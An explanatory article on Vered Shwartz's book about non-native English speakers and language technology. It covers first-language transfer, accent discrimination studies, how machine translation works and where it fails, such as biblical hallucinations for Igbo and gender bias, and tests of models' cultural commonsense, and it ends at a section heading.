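# Vered Shwartz's "Lost in Automatic Translation": Living in English with Language Technology

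## The book and the difficulties it describes

*Lost in Automatic Translation: Navigating Life in English in the Age of Language Technologies*, by Vered Shwartz, is a book for general readers about people who learned English as a foreign language and the software they use to get by in it. Cambridge University Press published the 206-page print edition on 21 August 2025 and the online edition on 8 October. An audiobook narrated by In Sook Diamond followed on 6 January 2026. Shwartz asks whether translation systems, voice assistants and chatbots will help non-native speakers master English and understand others better, or make learning the language unnecessary.

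Shwartz is a native Hebrew speaker who moved from Israel to the United States and then to Canada, and she also researches the language technology the book discusses. The Vector Institute's profile *Vered Shwartz* lists a doctorate from Bar-Ilan University, postdoctoral work at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and her current post as assistant professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia. The applied linguist Carrie Ankerstein, who reviewed the book for an academic mailing list (Ankerstein (2026), in *Reviews*), adds that Shwartz's doctorate dealt with the meanings of English words and that Shwartz worked on translation as an intern at Google in 2017.

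When Shwartz entered natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in 2013, few people knew the field. Shwartz (2025) recalls in the *Conclusion* that she told them she was teaching computers to speak English. Her own English was improving at the same time, and in UBC Language Sciences' *Q&A with Vered Shwartz* (2025) she gives this "parallel process" as her motive for writing. She writes in *Lost in Automatic Translation* that in her first year in the US, she had to rely on machine translation when she sought medical care and needed to explain where she felt pain and how badly. She uses the parallel mainly to arrange the material. She does not hold that people and machines acquire language alike, and her introduction states that the technology does not understand language as humans do.

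The book has eleven chapters in three parts. Part I, "Communicating in English", covers words and then grammar. Part II, "Understanding Cultural Norms and References", has five chapters on what speakers leave unsaid, figurative language, euphemism, expressions of time, measure and place, and the language of the internet. Part III, "Cultural Integration through Language", has four chapters on accent, taboo subjects, body language and identity. Part II fills 100 pages, while the other parts fill about 35 each. Those proportions fit Shwartz's view that vocabulary and grammar take a learner only as far as literal translation.

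Shwartz calls the people she writes about EFL speakers, from "English as a foreign language". Machine translation, which she also calls automatic translation, is translation by software such as Google Translate. Most such systems learn from parallel text, which is the same text in two languages. Their translations are judged on faithfulness, or how well they keep the meaning of the original, and fluency, or how naturally they read. A low-resource language has too little digital text to train a system well. One example is Igbo, which is spoken mainly in southeastern Nigeria.

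A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is, or which word comes next; the autocomplete on a phone is a small one. A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on LLMs. Both LLMs and current translation systems are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the input. Speech recognition turns speech into text, and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa depend on it. In a post on her publisher's blog, *AI Language Technologies are Powerful—But Not Without Limits* (2025), Shwartz describes an ordinary day using several of these tools: Gmail completes replies to the morning's emails, Siri gives the weather, a chatbot handles a missing order, and one click translates a friend's post.

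### First-language transfer

The first difficulty Shwartz describes arises before the speaker says anything in English. People who compose a thought in their native language and then translate it tend to carry over that language's words and grammar, which linguists call first-language transfer. According to Shwartz, mastering a second language means thinking in it.

Shwartz analyzes a piece of advice from an online article: "Do sports and eat balanced." The meaning is clear, but the English is wrong in several places. The adjective "balanced" needs a noun, as in "a balanced diet", but Hebrew speakers commonly omit it. (If the writer meant "balanced" to describe the eating, English would call for an adverb, and Shwartz doubts that "balancedly" is a word.) "Sports" makes English readers think of competition, whereas the writer probably meant exercise or fitness, which Hebrew can express with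 the same word. The opening "do" also leads the reader to expect a question. A speaker could stress "do" to signal a command or "sports" to signal a question, but a writer can't rely on spoken stress. The sentence is normal in Hebrew when translated word for word.

Shwartz could reconstruct the Hebrew because the author had an Israeli name and she knew what to look for. That knowledge also mattered when she made a similar mistake herself. In an academic paper, she wrote "private case" instead of "special case", translating the Hebrew phrase literally. Another Israeli researcher noticed, but her coauthors, one of them a native English speaker, did not. The phrase was grammatical and looked like a technical term, so a native reader had little reason to stop at it. This shows why transfer is hard to get rid of, though one anecdote cannot show how often it happens.

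Shwartz's *References* (2025) lists Robert Lado's *Linguistics across Cultures* (1957), a classic statement in language teaching of the view that learners find what resembles their own language easy and what differs from it hard. If Lado was right, Hebrew and Chinese speakers should make different mistakes in English, and a teacher could predict them by comparing each language with English.

### Grammar, phrasal verbs and false friends

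Much of the second chapter concerns small words. English speakers sit in a car but on a bus, and no rule that a learner could reasonably apply gives both prepositions. Determiners such as "the" and "a" trouble speakers of languages that lack one or both. Chinese and Russian have no articles, and Hebrew has an equivalent of "the" but not of "a". Some of Shwartz's section titles deliberately contain errors. "Listen the Music" lacks the preposition that English requires after "listen", and "More Better" marks the comparison twice. Negation is also difficult, because "no" does not always deny anything. Several works she cites discuss replies such as "yeah, no" and "no, totally", the second of which expresses agreement.

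Phrasal verbs offer a cleaner test of Lado's idea because some languages, such as Dutch and Swedish, have comparable verbs, while others, such as Chinese and Hebrew, do not. A phrasal verb joins a verb to a particle, as in "come in" or "give up". Some are literal, so a learner who knows "come" and "in" can work out what "come in" means. Others are figurative, such as "make up" in the sense of "invent", which a learner cannot work out from "make" and "up".

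Liao and Fukuya (2004), whose study Shwartz cites, studied Chinese learners of English. *Avoidance or phrasal verbs*, an earlier version of their paper, describes the design. Six groups of intermediate or advanced learners each took a multiple-choice, translation or recall test. A group of native speakers took the multiple-choice test for comparison. Intermediate learners tended to avoid phrasal verbs and choose one-word equivalents. Learners at both levels produced fewer figurative phrasal verbs than literal ones, but only in the translation test.

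Either skill or exposure could explain the difference between the levels. As Wang (2019) notes in *The avoidance of phrasal verbs by adult Chinese immigrants*, the advanced learners had also spent more than nine months at an American university, while the intermediate learners had spent less than nine months among English speakers. Wang tried to separate the two explanations by testing 55 people in Britain: 15 native speakers, 20 Chinese immigrants and 20 newly arrived Chinese students. Half of each Chinese group was advanced and half was intermediate. Everyone completed 20 short dialogues by choosing among four verbs.

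Native speakers picked the phrasal verb 92% of the time and advanced immigrants 94%. Advanced students picked it 82% of the time, intermediate immigrants 80% and intermediate students 71%, and all three groups differed significantly from the native speakers. Even after four to ten years in Britain, the intermediate immigrants chose only 73% of the figurative phrasal verbs, compared with 89% of the literal ones.

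These percentages are rough because each Chinese group had only ten people. The advanced immigrants also all held university degrees and used English at work, so the comparison cannot isolate what helped them. Still, both studies point to a form of transfer that produces no errors. The native language's influence shows only in which expressions the speaker leaves out. Someone who says "continue" for "go on" or "surrender" for "give up" has said nothing ungrammatical, so a teacher or grammar checker has nothing to correct.

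Similarities between languages can also mislead learners, which complicates Lado's rule. False friends are words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, such as English *gift* and German *Gift*, which means "poison". A learner who relies on the resemblance will make a mistake that a speaker of a more distant language would not. Shwartz discusses false friends in chapter 8, along with cognates, which are words with a common origin and often a similar meaning. In chapter 1, she describes words that learners mispronounce or confuse with similar-sounding ones. She ends that chapter by noting that proficiency depends on the subject, so a researcher may lecture in English with ease but struggle with small talk.

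### Taboo topics, gestures and accent

A sentence can be correct English and still be inappropriate. Idioms, euphemisms and a sense of which subjects to avoid all depend on cultural knowledge that learners usually acquire late. Chapter 9 covers profanity, sex, politics and personal questions in North America, where EFL speakers from more direct cultures may offend people unintentionally. Nonverbal signals also vary between cultures. Many people hold their fingertips together, pointing upward, to ask someone to wait, but Italians take the same gesture to mean roughly "What the hell are you saying?" Shwartz also discusses eye contact, tone of voice and facial expression, and Ankerstein highlights the finding that speakers of American English rely on faces more than speakers of Mandarin do.

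Accent is different because listeners notice it at once, whatever the speaker says. After moving to North America, Shwartz had to decide whether to keep hers as part of her identity or try to pass as American. She went to an accent coach, partly because voice assistants often failed to respond until she imitated an American accent. But the main pressure she describes comes from people, who may take a foreign accent as a sign of lower competence.

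Shwartz cites *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) for evidence on how people treat speakers based on their voices. Baugh, who is African American and grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, can speak African American Vernacular English, Chicano English and Standard American English. He phoned landlords around San Francisco who had advertised apartments, calling each one three times, once in each variety. The calls were at least 30 minutes apart, in varying order, and all opened with the same sentence. The researchers counted how often he got an appointment to see the apartment.

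| | East Palo Alto | Oakland | San Francisco | Palo Alto | Woodside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American Vernacular English | 79.3% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 48.3% | 28.7% |
| Chicano English | 61.9% | 58.3% | 53.2% | 31.9% | 21.8% |
| Standard American English | 57.6% | 68.7% | 71.9% | 63.1% | 70.1% |
| White share of population (1990) | 31.7% | 32.5% | 53.6% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Calls | 118 | 211 | 310 | 263 | 87 |

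In Woodside, where nearly everyone was white, the standard voice got appointments more than twice as often as either of the others, but in East Palo Alto it got them least often. Purnell and colleagues compare these rates with a "chance" level of 50%, which is hard to justify because there is no reason to expect half of all landlords to say yes. The comparison between voices within one town is much stronger, because the same man asked the same landlords for the same apartments. The calls in the table add up to 989. But the Woodside percentages correspond to whole numbers of appointments only if Baugh made 87 calls there in each variety, so the true total may be about three times as high.

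To test whether Baugh was performing caricatures, the researchers played recordings of him and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who had to choose each speaker's ethnicity and gender from six combinations. Guessing would be correct about 17% of the time. The students identified Baugh's three voices as intended 84%, 91% and 86% of the time, within the range for the other speakers.

Listeners can often identify a variety of English from a single word. In a further experiment, 50 white undergraduates at the University of Delaware heard only the word "hello", which lasted about four tenths of a second, and had to say which of the three varieties it came from. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They recognised the standard "hello" in 88% of cases and the Chicano one in 80%, but the African American one in only 46%, and they mistook it for standard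 English almost as often. Purnell and colleagues warn against concluding from the lower Chicano English figures that landlords discriminate more against Hispanic callers, because Baugh's Chicano English may simply have been easier to recognise.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to EFL speakers, because all three varieties are native American speech and one man made all the calls. Shwartz's references include a study closer to her subject, Kalin and Rayko (1978), on discrimination against job candidates with foreign accents. The telephone experiment also shows why the people affected may never find out. A caller who is told that the apartment is taken has no reason to be suspicious, and Baugh could detect the pattern only because he called back in another voice.

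### The cost of living in English

In chapter 11, *Language and Identity* (2025), Shwartz writes that people who overcome these difficulties and come to use English in daily life may lose some command of their native language. They forget words and code-switch, moving into English in the middle of a conversation in their first language. Their sense of self may also change, adapting to each language they speak.

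Shwartz draws on Ludmila Isurin's research into how people forget a first language and on Helena Halmari's 2005 study of Finnish–English speakers, "I'm Forgetting Both". Her sources on identity include Luna, Ringberg and Peracchio (2008), who studied "frame switching", in which bicultural people shift from one culture's way of seeing things to another's.

Chapter 11 lists code-switching as a symptom of language loss, while a section title in chapter 8 calls it "The Power of Bilingualism". The two descriptions are compatible if what matters is whether the speaker has a choice. A bilingual speaker may switch to English because the English word is more exact, or because the Hebrew word won't come to mind.

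## How translation and speech systems work, and where they fail

Shwartz describes three generations of machine translation, which differ in where a system gets its knowledge of the two languages. In the first, translators had to compile dictionaries and grammar rules for every pair of languages, and programmers had to turn them into code. IBM developed a program of this kind during the Cold War to translate Russian into English. Adding another language, such as Hungarian, required hiring people who knew it.

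### Statistics over parallel text

The second generation of translation systems used existing human translations. Given enough Hungarian books with English translations, a program can match phrases in each Hungarian sentence with phrases in its English counterpart and count how often each pairing occurs, producing a long table of phrases and their possible translations. Shwartz places these systems in the early 2000s, although IBM researchers had published the basic method around 1990.

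The table alone doesn't settle on a translation, because many words have several. *Különböző* can become "different", "diverse" or "distinct", and any of them will usually do. *Kormány* is harder, since it means either "government" or "steering wheel". Shwartz explains in words that the system balances faithfulness against fluency. The usual formula is:

choose the English sentence e that maximises P(f|e) × P(e)

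Here f is the foreign sentence, in this case the Hungarian one. P(e) is the probability of the sentence e occurring in English, which measures fluency. A language model computes it by multiplying the probability of each word, given the words before it. P(f|e) is the probability of the Hungarian sentence as a translation of e, which measures faithfulness.

A system translating from Hungarian to English can rank each English candidate e using the probability of the Hungarian sentence f given e, because by Bayes' rule P(e|f) equals P(f|e) × P(e) / P(f). P(f) doesn't affect the ranking, since the Hungarian sentence is the same for every candidate. Splitting the calculation this way also means that any English text can be used to train P(e), since only P(f|e) requires parallel text.

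Suppose the Hungarian sentence asks where the *kormány* is in this car. Hungarian has other words for a steering wheel, such as *volán*, so "steering wheel" is less likely to be translated as *kormány* than "government" is. The calculation might run as follows, with invented numbers.

| English candidate | Faithfulness, P(f given e) | Fluency, P(e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the government in this car? | 0.8 | 0.000001 | 0.0000008 |
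| Where is the steering wheel in this car? | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |

Faithfulness alone would favour "government" by two to one. But people rarely write about governments in cars, so fluency favours "steering wheel" by a hundred to one. Together, the two factors favour "steering wheel" by fifty to one.

P(e) can also do harm because it reflects what people tend to write, whether or not it is true. Shwartz notes that a language model scores "he eats pizza" above "he eat pizza", but also "good Italian food" above "good British food". A correct translation that says something unusual therefore gets a lower P(e).

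### Neural translation

Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers, which multiply them by adjustable weights. During training, a program changes the weights until the outputs come close to the expected ones. Shwartz describes a translator made of two such networks. One, the encoder, converts a Hungarian sentence into a vector, an array of numbers that represents its meaning. The other, the decoder, turns that vector into English word by word.

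The first neural translators, around 2014, worked that way, but Google's 2016 system did not. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), which Shwartz cites for the change, describes an encoder that produces a list of vectors, one for each symbol in the source sentence. A third component, attention, connects the list to the decoder.

Attention repeats the same steps for every symbol of the translation. It gives each source vector a score that depends on what the decoder has just produced. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, multiplies each vector by its weight, and adds up the results. From this weighted sum and the translation so far, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next symbol. It stops when it outputs a special end-of-sentence symbol. When the English translation needs "steering wheel", most of the weight can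 fall on *kormány* and the Hungarian word for "car". If a single vector represented the whole source sentence instead, it would have to hold fifty words in the same space as five.

Google's system also addressed two known weaknesses of neural translation. A fixed vocabulary can't cover rare words, so the system split words into pieces, such as "fe" and "ud" for "feud". A set of 32,000 pieces was enough to spell out unfamiliar names. Neural systems also tended to leave parts of the source sentence untranslated, so Wu and colleagues lowered the scores of translations that left parts out.

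Neural translation systems compute the probability of a translation as the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each of which depends on the source sentence and the symbols already produced. Their translations are usually better than those of earlier systems, but they no longer measure faithfulness to the source separately from fluency.

Shwartz also writes that a neural system learns a custom function for each pair of languages. Many later systems use one model for all their languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents models from Meta that translate from about 1,600 languages, up from 200 in the company's earlier system. Sharing a model can help small languages. The models translate some languages well despite having almost no parallel text for them, and Alastruey and colleagues suspect that these languages benefit from their similarity to better-documented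 ones.

### What the "60 percent" measured

Shwartz quotes Google's figure of a "60 percent reduction in translation errors" for its 2016 neural system. The figure comes from human ratings, not a count of errors. For each of six language directions, Google took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages saw translations of each sentence by the old statistical system, the neural system and a human translator side by side, and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

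| Direction | Share of gap closed | Human | Neural | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 |
| English to French | 64% | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 |

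The percentages match how much of the gap between the old system and the human translators the new system closed. From English to Spanish, for example, the neural system closed 0.543 points of a 0.619-point gap. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the same ratings would give reductions of only 25% to 49%. The new system improved on the old one in every translation direction, but the human translators averaged only about 5, and Wu and colleagues concede that the raters did not always fully understand the sentences. They also describe the sentences as relatively simple and leave longer texts for later work.

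Tests have since become much harder. For the 2025 round of WMT, the field's annual competition, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues evaluated 60 systems on deliberately difficult material, including whole documents (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Dranch, a coauthor of that paper, points out in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025) that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task. By September 2026, the best systems had mostly "solved" an older test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, according to Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026).

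LLMs also allow a different way of translating, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026). In the University of Amsterdam's entry, an LLM writes a series of candidate translations for each passage. LLM judges then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes is chosen. Shwartz's account of the encoder and decoder therefore explains the systems of the late 2010s better than the strongest ones of 2026.

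### Igbo and other low-resource languages

In 2018, news outlets reported that Google Translate was producing religious passages unrelated to the input. Shwartz reproduced the effect by selecting Igbo as the source language and typing the letter "i" 76 times, separated by spaces. The English output began "As it is written in the book of the law of Moses". A slightly different string of gibberish produced the question "Who has been using these technologies for a long time?"

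This hallucination has two causes. First, every training example pairs a sentence with its translation, so none shows the system what to do with input that isn't a sentence. It treats all input as valid and returns the most probable English. Second, when the source contains no useful information, the English words already produced still make some continuations more likely than others, so the output follows the patterns of the English training text.

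The second cause explains why those patterns were biblical. Scripture exists in far more languages than most other books, so Shwartz reasons that it probably makes up much of the training data for a language like Igbo. Meta's data from 2026 support this. The Bible supplied Alastruey and colleagues with about 600 million sentences in some 1,600 languages, more than any other source they list except a collection of dictionaries. Translators keep its chapters and verses, so a program can easily line up any two versions. But Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a narrow range of subjects, often in old and formal language.

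They also found that quality depends heavily on the amount of parallel text. It improves at about 40,000 items, mostly single sentences, which is roughly the Bible plus one other source. It improves again above one million items, the threshold they use to separate low-resource languages from the rest.

Igbo translation has improved, but it still lags. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken translation between English and several Nigerian languages. For each direction, three bilingual speakers rated translations of 100 recorded sentences on a scale of 0 to 100, considering both meaning and pronunciation. One system used Google's Gemini 3.1 to translate the recording directly into text in the other language, which a speech synthesiser then read aloud. Another chained separate programs for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis.

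| System and direction | Igbo | Yorùbá | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1, into English | 72.8 | 93.2 | 99.2 |
| Chained programs, into English | 47.5 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1, from English | 83.4 | 94.0 | 88.5 |
| Chained programs, from English | 73.9 | 76.0 | 82.1 |

Igbo came last in every row, but a score of 72.8 is still far better than the 2018 output. Because the speakers read real sentences, the test can't show whether Gemini would now reject a meaningless string of 76 letters.

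Translation quality now varies too much among low-resource languages to generalize about them as a group. Shwartz did so in November 2025, writing in *AI Language Technologies are Powerful* that translation is "far worse" for low-resource languages such as Igbo than for English and French. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026), people rated LLM translations from English into two low-resource languages on a five-point scale. Translations into Hausa scored between 4.0 and 4.5, while those into Fongbe, a language of Benin, scored between 1.0 and 2.2.

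Translation quality also depends on the direction. In Meta's human evaluation, also on a five-point scale, translations from better-resourced into low-resource languages averaged 2.99, compared with 3.26 the other way. The strongest competing systems scored 1.61 and 2.69. Alastruey and colleagues explain that models can often interpret a language they can't reliably produce. Speakers of low-resource languages may therefore find software more useful for making themselves understood in English than for understanding the reply. Maltais and colleagues found the reverse for Igbo, possibly because their systems had to process spoken Igbo before translating it.

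### Translating through a third language

When parallel text is too scarce for a pair such as Hungarian and Igbo, a system can translate the Hungarian into English and then the English into Igbo. The second step works only from the English, so it passes on any mistakes from the first and may add its own. If each step preserved the meaning of 90% of sentences, and mistakes occurred independently, two steps would preserve 81% and five would preserve 59%.

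As a student, Shwartz built a "Bad Translator" that exaggerates the effect by translating English text through several random languages and back. It turned "Thou shalt not kill" into "You must remove" and "Thou shalt not steal" into "Woman".

Translating through English can lose information even if neither translation contains a mistake. Hebrew and Arabic have different words for "you" depending on whether the speaker is addressing a man or a woman. English uses the same word for both, so a system that translates from Hebrew to Arabic through English loses the distinction and has to pick an Arabic form without it.

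### The Facebook arrest

In 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in Israel posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer. He added a good-morning greeting, a single Arabic word pronounced "ysabechhum" that literally means something like "may God bless them". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

Shwartz suggests that the software may have confused the word with a similar one, "ydbachhum", which means "slaughter them". When she looked up the greeting on the translation website Reverso in 2024, the site flagged it as inappropriate, and she thinks the reason was probably the same.

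A one-word caption is hard to translate with any of the methods described above because no surrounding sentence rules out the wrong reading. Shwartz makes a similar point about menus, whose short entries tend to be translated worse than full sentences. One hotel in Saudi Arabia offered its guests "A period of cream", which is at least recognizable as a mistake. "Attack them" is an ordinary phrase, so readers had no reason to question it, just as they had no reason to question "private case" in Shwartz's own paper.

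### Doctors, nurses and pronouns

In a review for *The Linguist* (2026), a magazine for language professionals, Ross Smith highlights another of the book's examples, software that makes a doctor "he" and a nurse "she". The problem arises when English requires information that the source lacks. Hungarian, for example, uses the pronoun *ő* for both men and women. In the formula for statistical translation, "he is a nurse" and "she is a nurse" are then about equally faithful to the Hungarian, so the choice depends on P(e). If "she is a nurse" is more common in English text, the software chooses it every time, which turns a tendency in the training data into a rule. Training also pushes a neural system towards the more likely word.

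Translation out of English has the opposite problem. Alastruey and colleagues note that "I" and "you" don't indicate gender, and that even professional translators can't resolve such cases without being told who is speaking, so they gave their translators whole paragraphs and a description of the people involved. Software that translates whole documents can sometimes find the gender in an earlier sentence. When the text doesn't specify it, the fair solution is to offer both masculine and feminine versions, as Google Translate has done for some languages.

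Smith calls the bias "an enduring issue" but gives no measurements. The studies of gender bias that Shwartz lists date from 2016 to 2023, so they show that the problem existed, but not how often the LLMs of 2026 still make the mistake.

### Accented speech

The same formula can also describe speech recognition, with sound in place of Hungarian. The system looks for the text that best fits the recording and is also plausible English. It learns how words sound from transcribed recordings, so its estimates are worse for voices that are rare in the training data. Ankerstein reports from the book that this is why recognition works best for American English, particularly for male voices.

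A foreign accent can cause errors in the first half of the calculation. Hebrew does not distinguish the vowels of "ship" and "sheep", so a Hebrew speaker may pronounce the two alike. In a long sentence about a harbour, the system can use the surrounding words to correct the error. It has no such context when someone says only "Alexa", which may be why Shwartz had to put on an American accent before her devices would respond.

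The tests by Maltais and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on newer systems. Their English recordings came from speakers in northern and southern Nigeria, and Gemini's translations of English speech into the three languages scored between 83 and 94, so Nigerian accents were evidently no great obstacle. But the speakers were reading prepared sentences, and the researchers had replaced any test recordings that had poor sound. They also had no matching recordings by American speakers, so the scores aren't enough to establish whether an accent gap remains. To measure one, researchers would have to give the same system the same sentences in native and foreign accents, much as Baugh gave landlords the same opening line in three voices.

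## Unstated meaning and cultural assumptions in language models

Even when a speech recogniser or translator gets every word right, the listener may misunderstand, because speakers leave out what they expect others to know. In UBC Language Sciences' *LangSci Meets AI Series #3* (2024), Shwartz imagines sending a robot to buy eggs. It comes back with broken ones because nobody told it that eggs are fragile and that the buyer wants them whole. In its summary of chapter 3, Cambridge University Press notes that such common sense often helps EFL speakers make up for limited English. But some everyday knowledge, such as how much to tip, differs between cultures, so an EFL speaker's common sense can also mislead them.

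The book's examples involve four problems. Ambiguous wording has more than one meaning. Figurative language means something other than its literal meaning. Underspecified language omits a detail, such as a unit of measurement, that the writer expects the reader to supply. Cultural commonsense is everyday knowledge that people share within a culture but not across all cultures.

### Ambiguity and figurative language

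Shwartz illustrates ambiguity with the newspaper headline "Stevie Wonder announces he'll be having kidney surgery during London concert". The last three words can describe when he makes the announcement or when he has the surgery. Grammar doesn't settle which, and if anything it favours the wrong reading, because "surgery" comes right before "during London concert". Readers choose correctly because they know that surgeons don't operate on stage. According to Ankerstein, the book records that ChatGPT misinterpreted the headline in 2023. In UBC Science's *ChatGPT has read almost the whole internet* (2024), however, Shwartz says that the latest version could distinguish an adult's mud pie, a dessert, from the kind a child makes out of mud.

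Shwartz illustrates figurative language by comparing phrases that look alike. "Olive oil" is oil from olives and "cuticle oil" is oil for cuticles, but "snake oil" is a worthless product sold as a cure. In her introduction, she warns that translation systems may take such expressions literally, which would confuse a foreign reader.

Nothing in the phrases "olive oil" and "cuticle oil" indicates whether the first noun is the source of the oil or the place to put it. Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, tested whether language models could state such relations. They gave GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, ten noun compounds with explanations, then asked it to explain others. For "access road", it produced "road that provides access". A majority vote of three crowd workers determined whether each explanation was acceptable.

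The judges accepted 95.64% of GPT-3's explanations of established compounds, but only 65.35% of those from T5, an older model that the researchers had trained specifically for the task. Standard automatic scores ranked T5 higher because they measure similarity to reference answers, whose style T5 had learned to copy.

GPT-3 could have memorised definitions of familiar compounds, so Coil and Shwartz also assembled 105 rare or new ones, such as "chocolate crocodile". The judges accepted 88 of GPT-3's explanations for these (83.81%) and 77 of those written by other crowd workers (73.33%), a modest difference. Coil and Shwartz doubt that the human score shows what people can do, because the workers earned 12 cents per answer, which gave them reason to hurry, and the judges rejected some human explanations that the researchers found reasonable.

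GPT-3 once explained "chocolate crocodile" as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", ignoring the word "chocolate". The researchers searched a large collection of web pages for the three- to five-word sequences in GPT-3's explanations. For established compounds, correct explanations shared more of these sequences with the web pages than incorrect ones did, but for new compounds, the incorrect explanations shared more. GPT-3 was apparently partly repeating text from the web, which works only for phrases already explained there.

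Most of the paper's examples are literal, so its scores reflect how models handle unstated relations between nouns more than how they handle idioms like "snake oil". The version of GPT-3 is also from 2022, so the results are best read as a record of what models could do then.

### The oven at 180 degrees

Shwartz's favourite example of underspecified language is a Hebrew cake recipe that called for preheating the oven to 180 degrees. She put it through Google Translate for her Canadian partner, and the English version also read "180 degrees". Israeli readers assume Celsius, while her partner's recipes use Fahrenheit. The recipe meant 356 degrees Fahrenheit. Her partner knew enough about baking not to set the oven to 180 degrees Fahrenheit, which is too cool to boil water.

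The translation was faithful and fluent, so the problem would not have shown up in either of the usual measures of quality. Shwartz attributes it to missing context, because translation software generally doesn't know who wrote a text or who will read it. But a recipe in Hebrew almost certainly uses Celsius, so the software could have added the word "Celsius" without knowing anything about the reader. Converting the number to Fahrenheit would have required knowing where the reader was.

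Translating into English can require a choice that the source language leaves open, as with the Hungarian pronoun *ő*. Romanians use one greeting, "La mulți ani" (literally "many years"), for both birthdays and the new year. A relative of Shwartz's who speaks no English once sent a "happy birthday" message on 31 December. A person who saw the date would guess the intended meaning, but a program that receives only the phrase has to choose between the two meanings.

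### When does the afternoon start?

Shwartz, as a Hebrew speaker, thinks of the afternoon as starting at around 4, while an American thinks of it as starting soon after 12. Two people who agree to meet "early in the afternoon" could therefore miss each other by hours, even though both know the word and neither has made a grammatical mistake.

In *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, Shwartz (2022) tried to measure such differences and see whether software could learn them. She asked 100 crowd workers in the United States, 100 in India, 91 in Brazil and 58 in Italy when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night begin and end. They largely agreed about morning and noon but differed about afternoon and evening. Many Brazilians pointed out that Portuguese has one word, *noite*, for both evening and night.

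The average start of night in the Brazilian answers was 3:16 pm, which is implausibly early. Some of the averages may be too early because of how midnight was counted. If one person answers 9 pm and another answers midnight, and the calculation treats midnight as hour zero, the average is 10:30 am.

Shwartz then compared several ways of predicting the times without a survey. One method searched Wikipedia for clock times in the same paragraph as a word such as "evening" and counted them by hour. A program then chose start and end times so the five periods followed one another without overlapping and covered as many of the counted times as possible. Two other methods used multilingual BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, with sentences such as "It happened in the evening, at ___" or "The evening starts at ___".

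For comparison, Shwartz used data on when people tweet greetings from *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2018). The average "good night" came at 19:49 in the UK, at 21:10 in Canada, and after midnight in some southern European countries. The table shows the percentage of minutes in the day for which each method chose a word that matched the survey.

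| Method | English (US) | Hindi (India) | Italian (Italy) | Portuguese (Brazil) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times in Wikipedia | 84.3 | 80.4 | 90.1 | 65.0 |
| BERT, typical hours | 63.3 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 77.3 |
| BERT, start and end | 49.2 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 95.5 |
| Greetings on Twitter | 80.7 | 60.7 | 71.9 | 79.5 |

Counting times in Wikipedia worked best everywhere except Brazil. The 95.5% for Portuguese came from an easier test, because the scoring accepted any word that the survey allowed for a given minute, and the Brazilian periods overlapped heavily. The Hindi results are hard to interpret because only 16% of the Indian respondents were native Hindi speakers.

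Shwartz applied the Wikipedia method to 23 more languages, for which she had no survey answers. Some of the results were clearly wrong. The method gave Finnish a 20-hour night, because about 82% of the clock times the program found in Finnish appeared near the word for "night". In a sample of 25 English passages, three of the supposed clock times were Bible verses, such as 1:19. For Hebrew, the method put the afternoon between noon and 6 pm, which conflicts with Shwartz's sense that it starts around 4. Without a survey of Hebrew speakers, there is no way to tell whether her usage is typical or the program was wrong.

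### Emoji and memes

The meanings of pictures are also partly cultural. Ankerstein cites the book's example of the angel emoji, which suggests innocence in the West and death in China. Memes are also difficult to interpret because the picture usually stands for something else. Given one meme about a child drowning in a pool, a model called MiniGPT4 described the person as having fun.

That model was one of three tested in *MemeCap* (Hwang and Shwartz, 2023). The researchers collected 6,384 memes from Reddit, paid people to write down what each poster meant, and then had the models do the same. Students in their lab judged the answers for 30 memes. The models scored 36.6 points lower than people on conveying the right meaning and 18.4 points lower on avoiding invented details. The models' answers often took the picture literally or just repeated the text inside it.

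The models' main difficulty seems to have been working out what the cartoon cat or the smile stood for, rather than seeing the picture. LLaMA, a text-only model, worked from a written description of the image, yet it did about as well on automatic measures as the best model that received the image.

Models soon became good enough for researchers to use them for this kind of work. In *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes*, Deng, Belongie and Christensen (2025) used such models to caption more than 33,000 memes and label their literary devices, replacing slow manual work. But all of those memes came from 50 popular templates, and a model that can explain a famous template may still miss a joke that circulates in only one country. *MemeCap* can't be used to test whether models understand such jokes either, because everyone who explained its memes lived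 in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

### The North American lens

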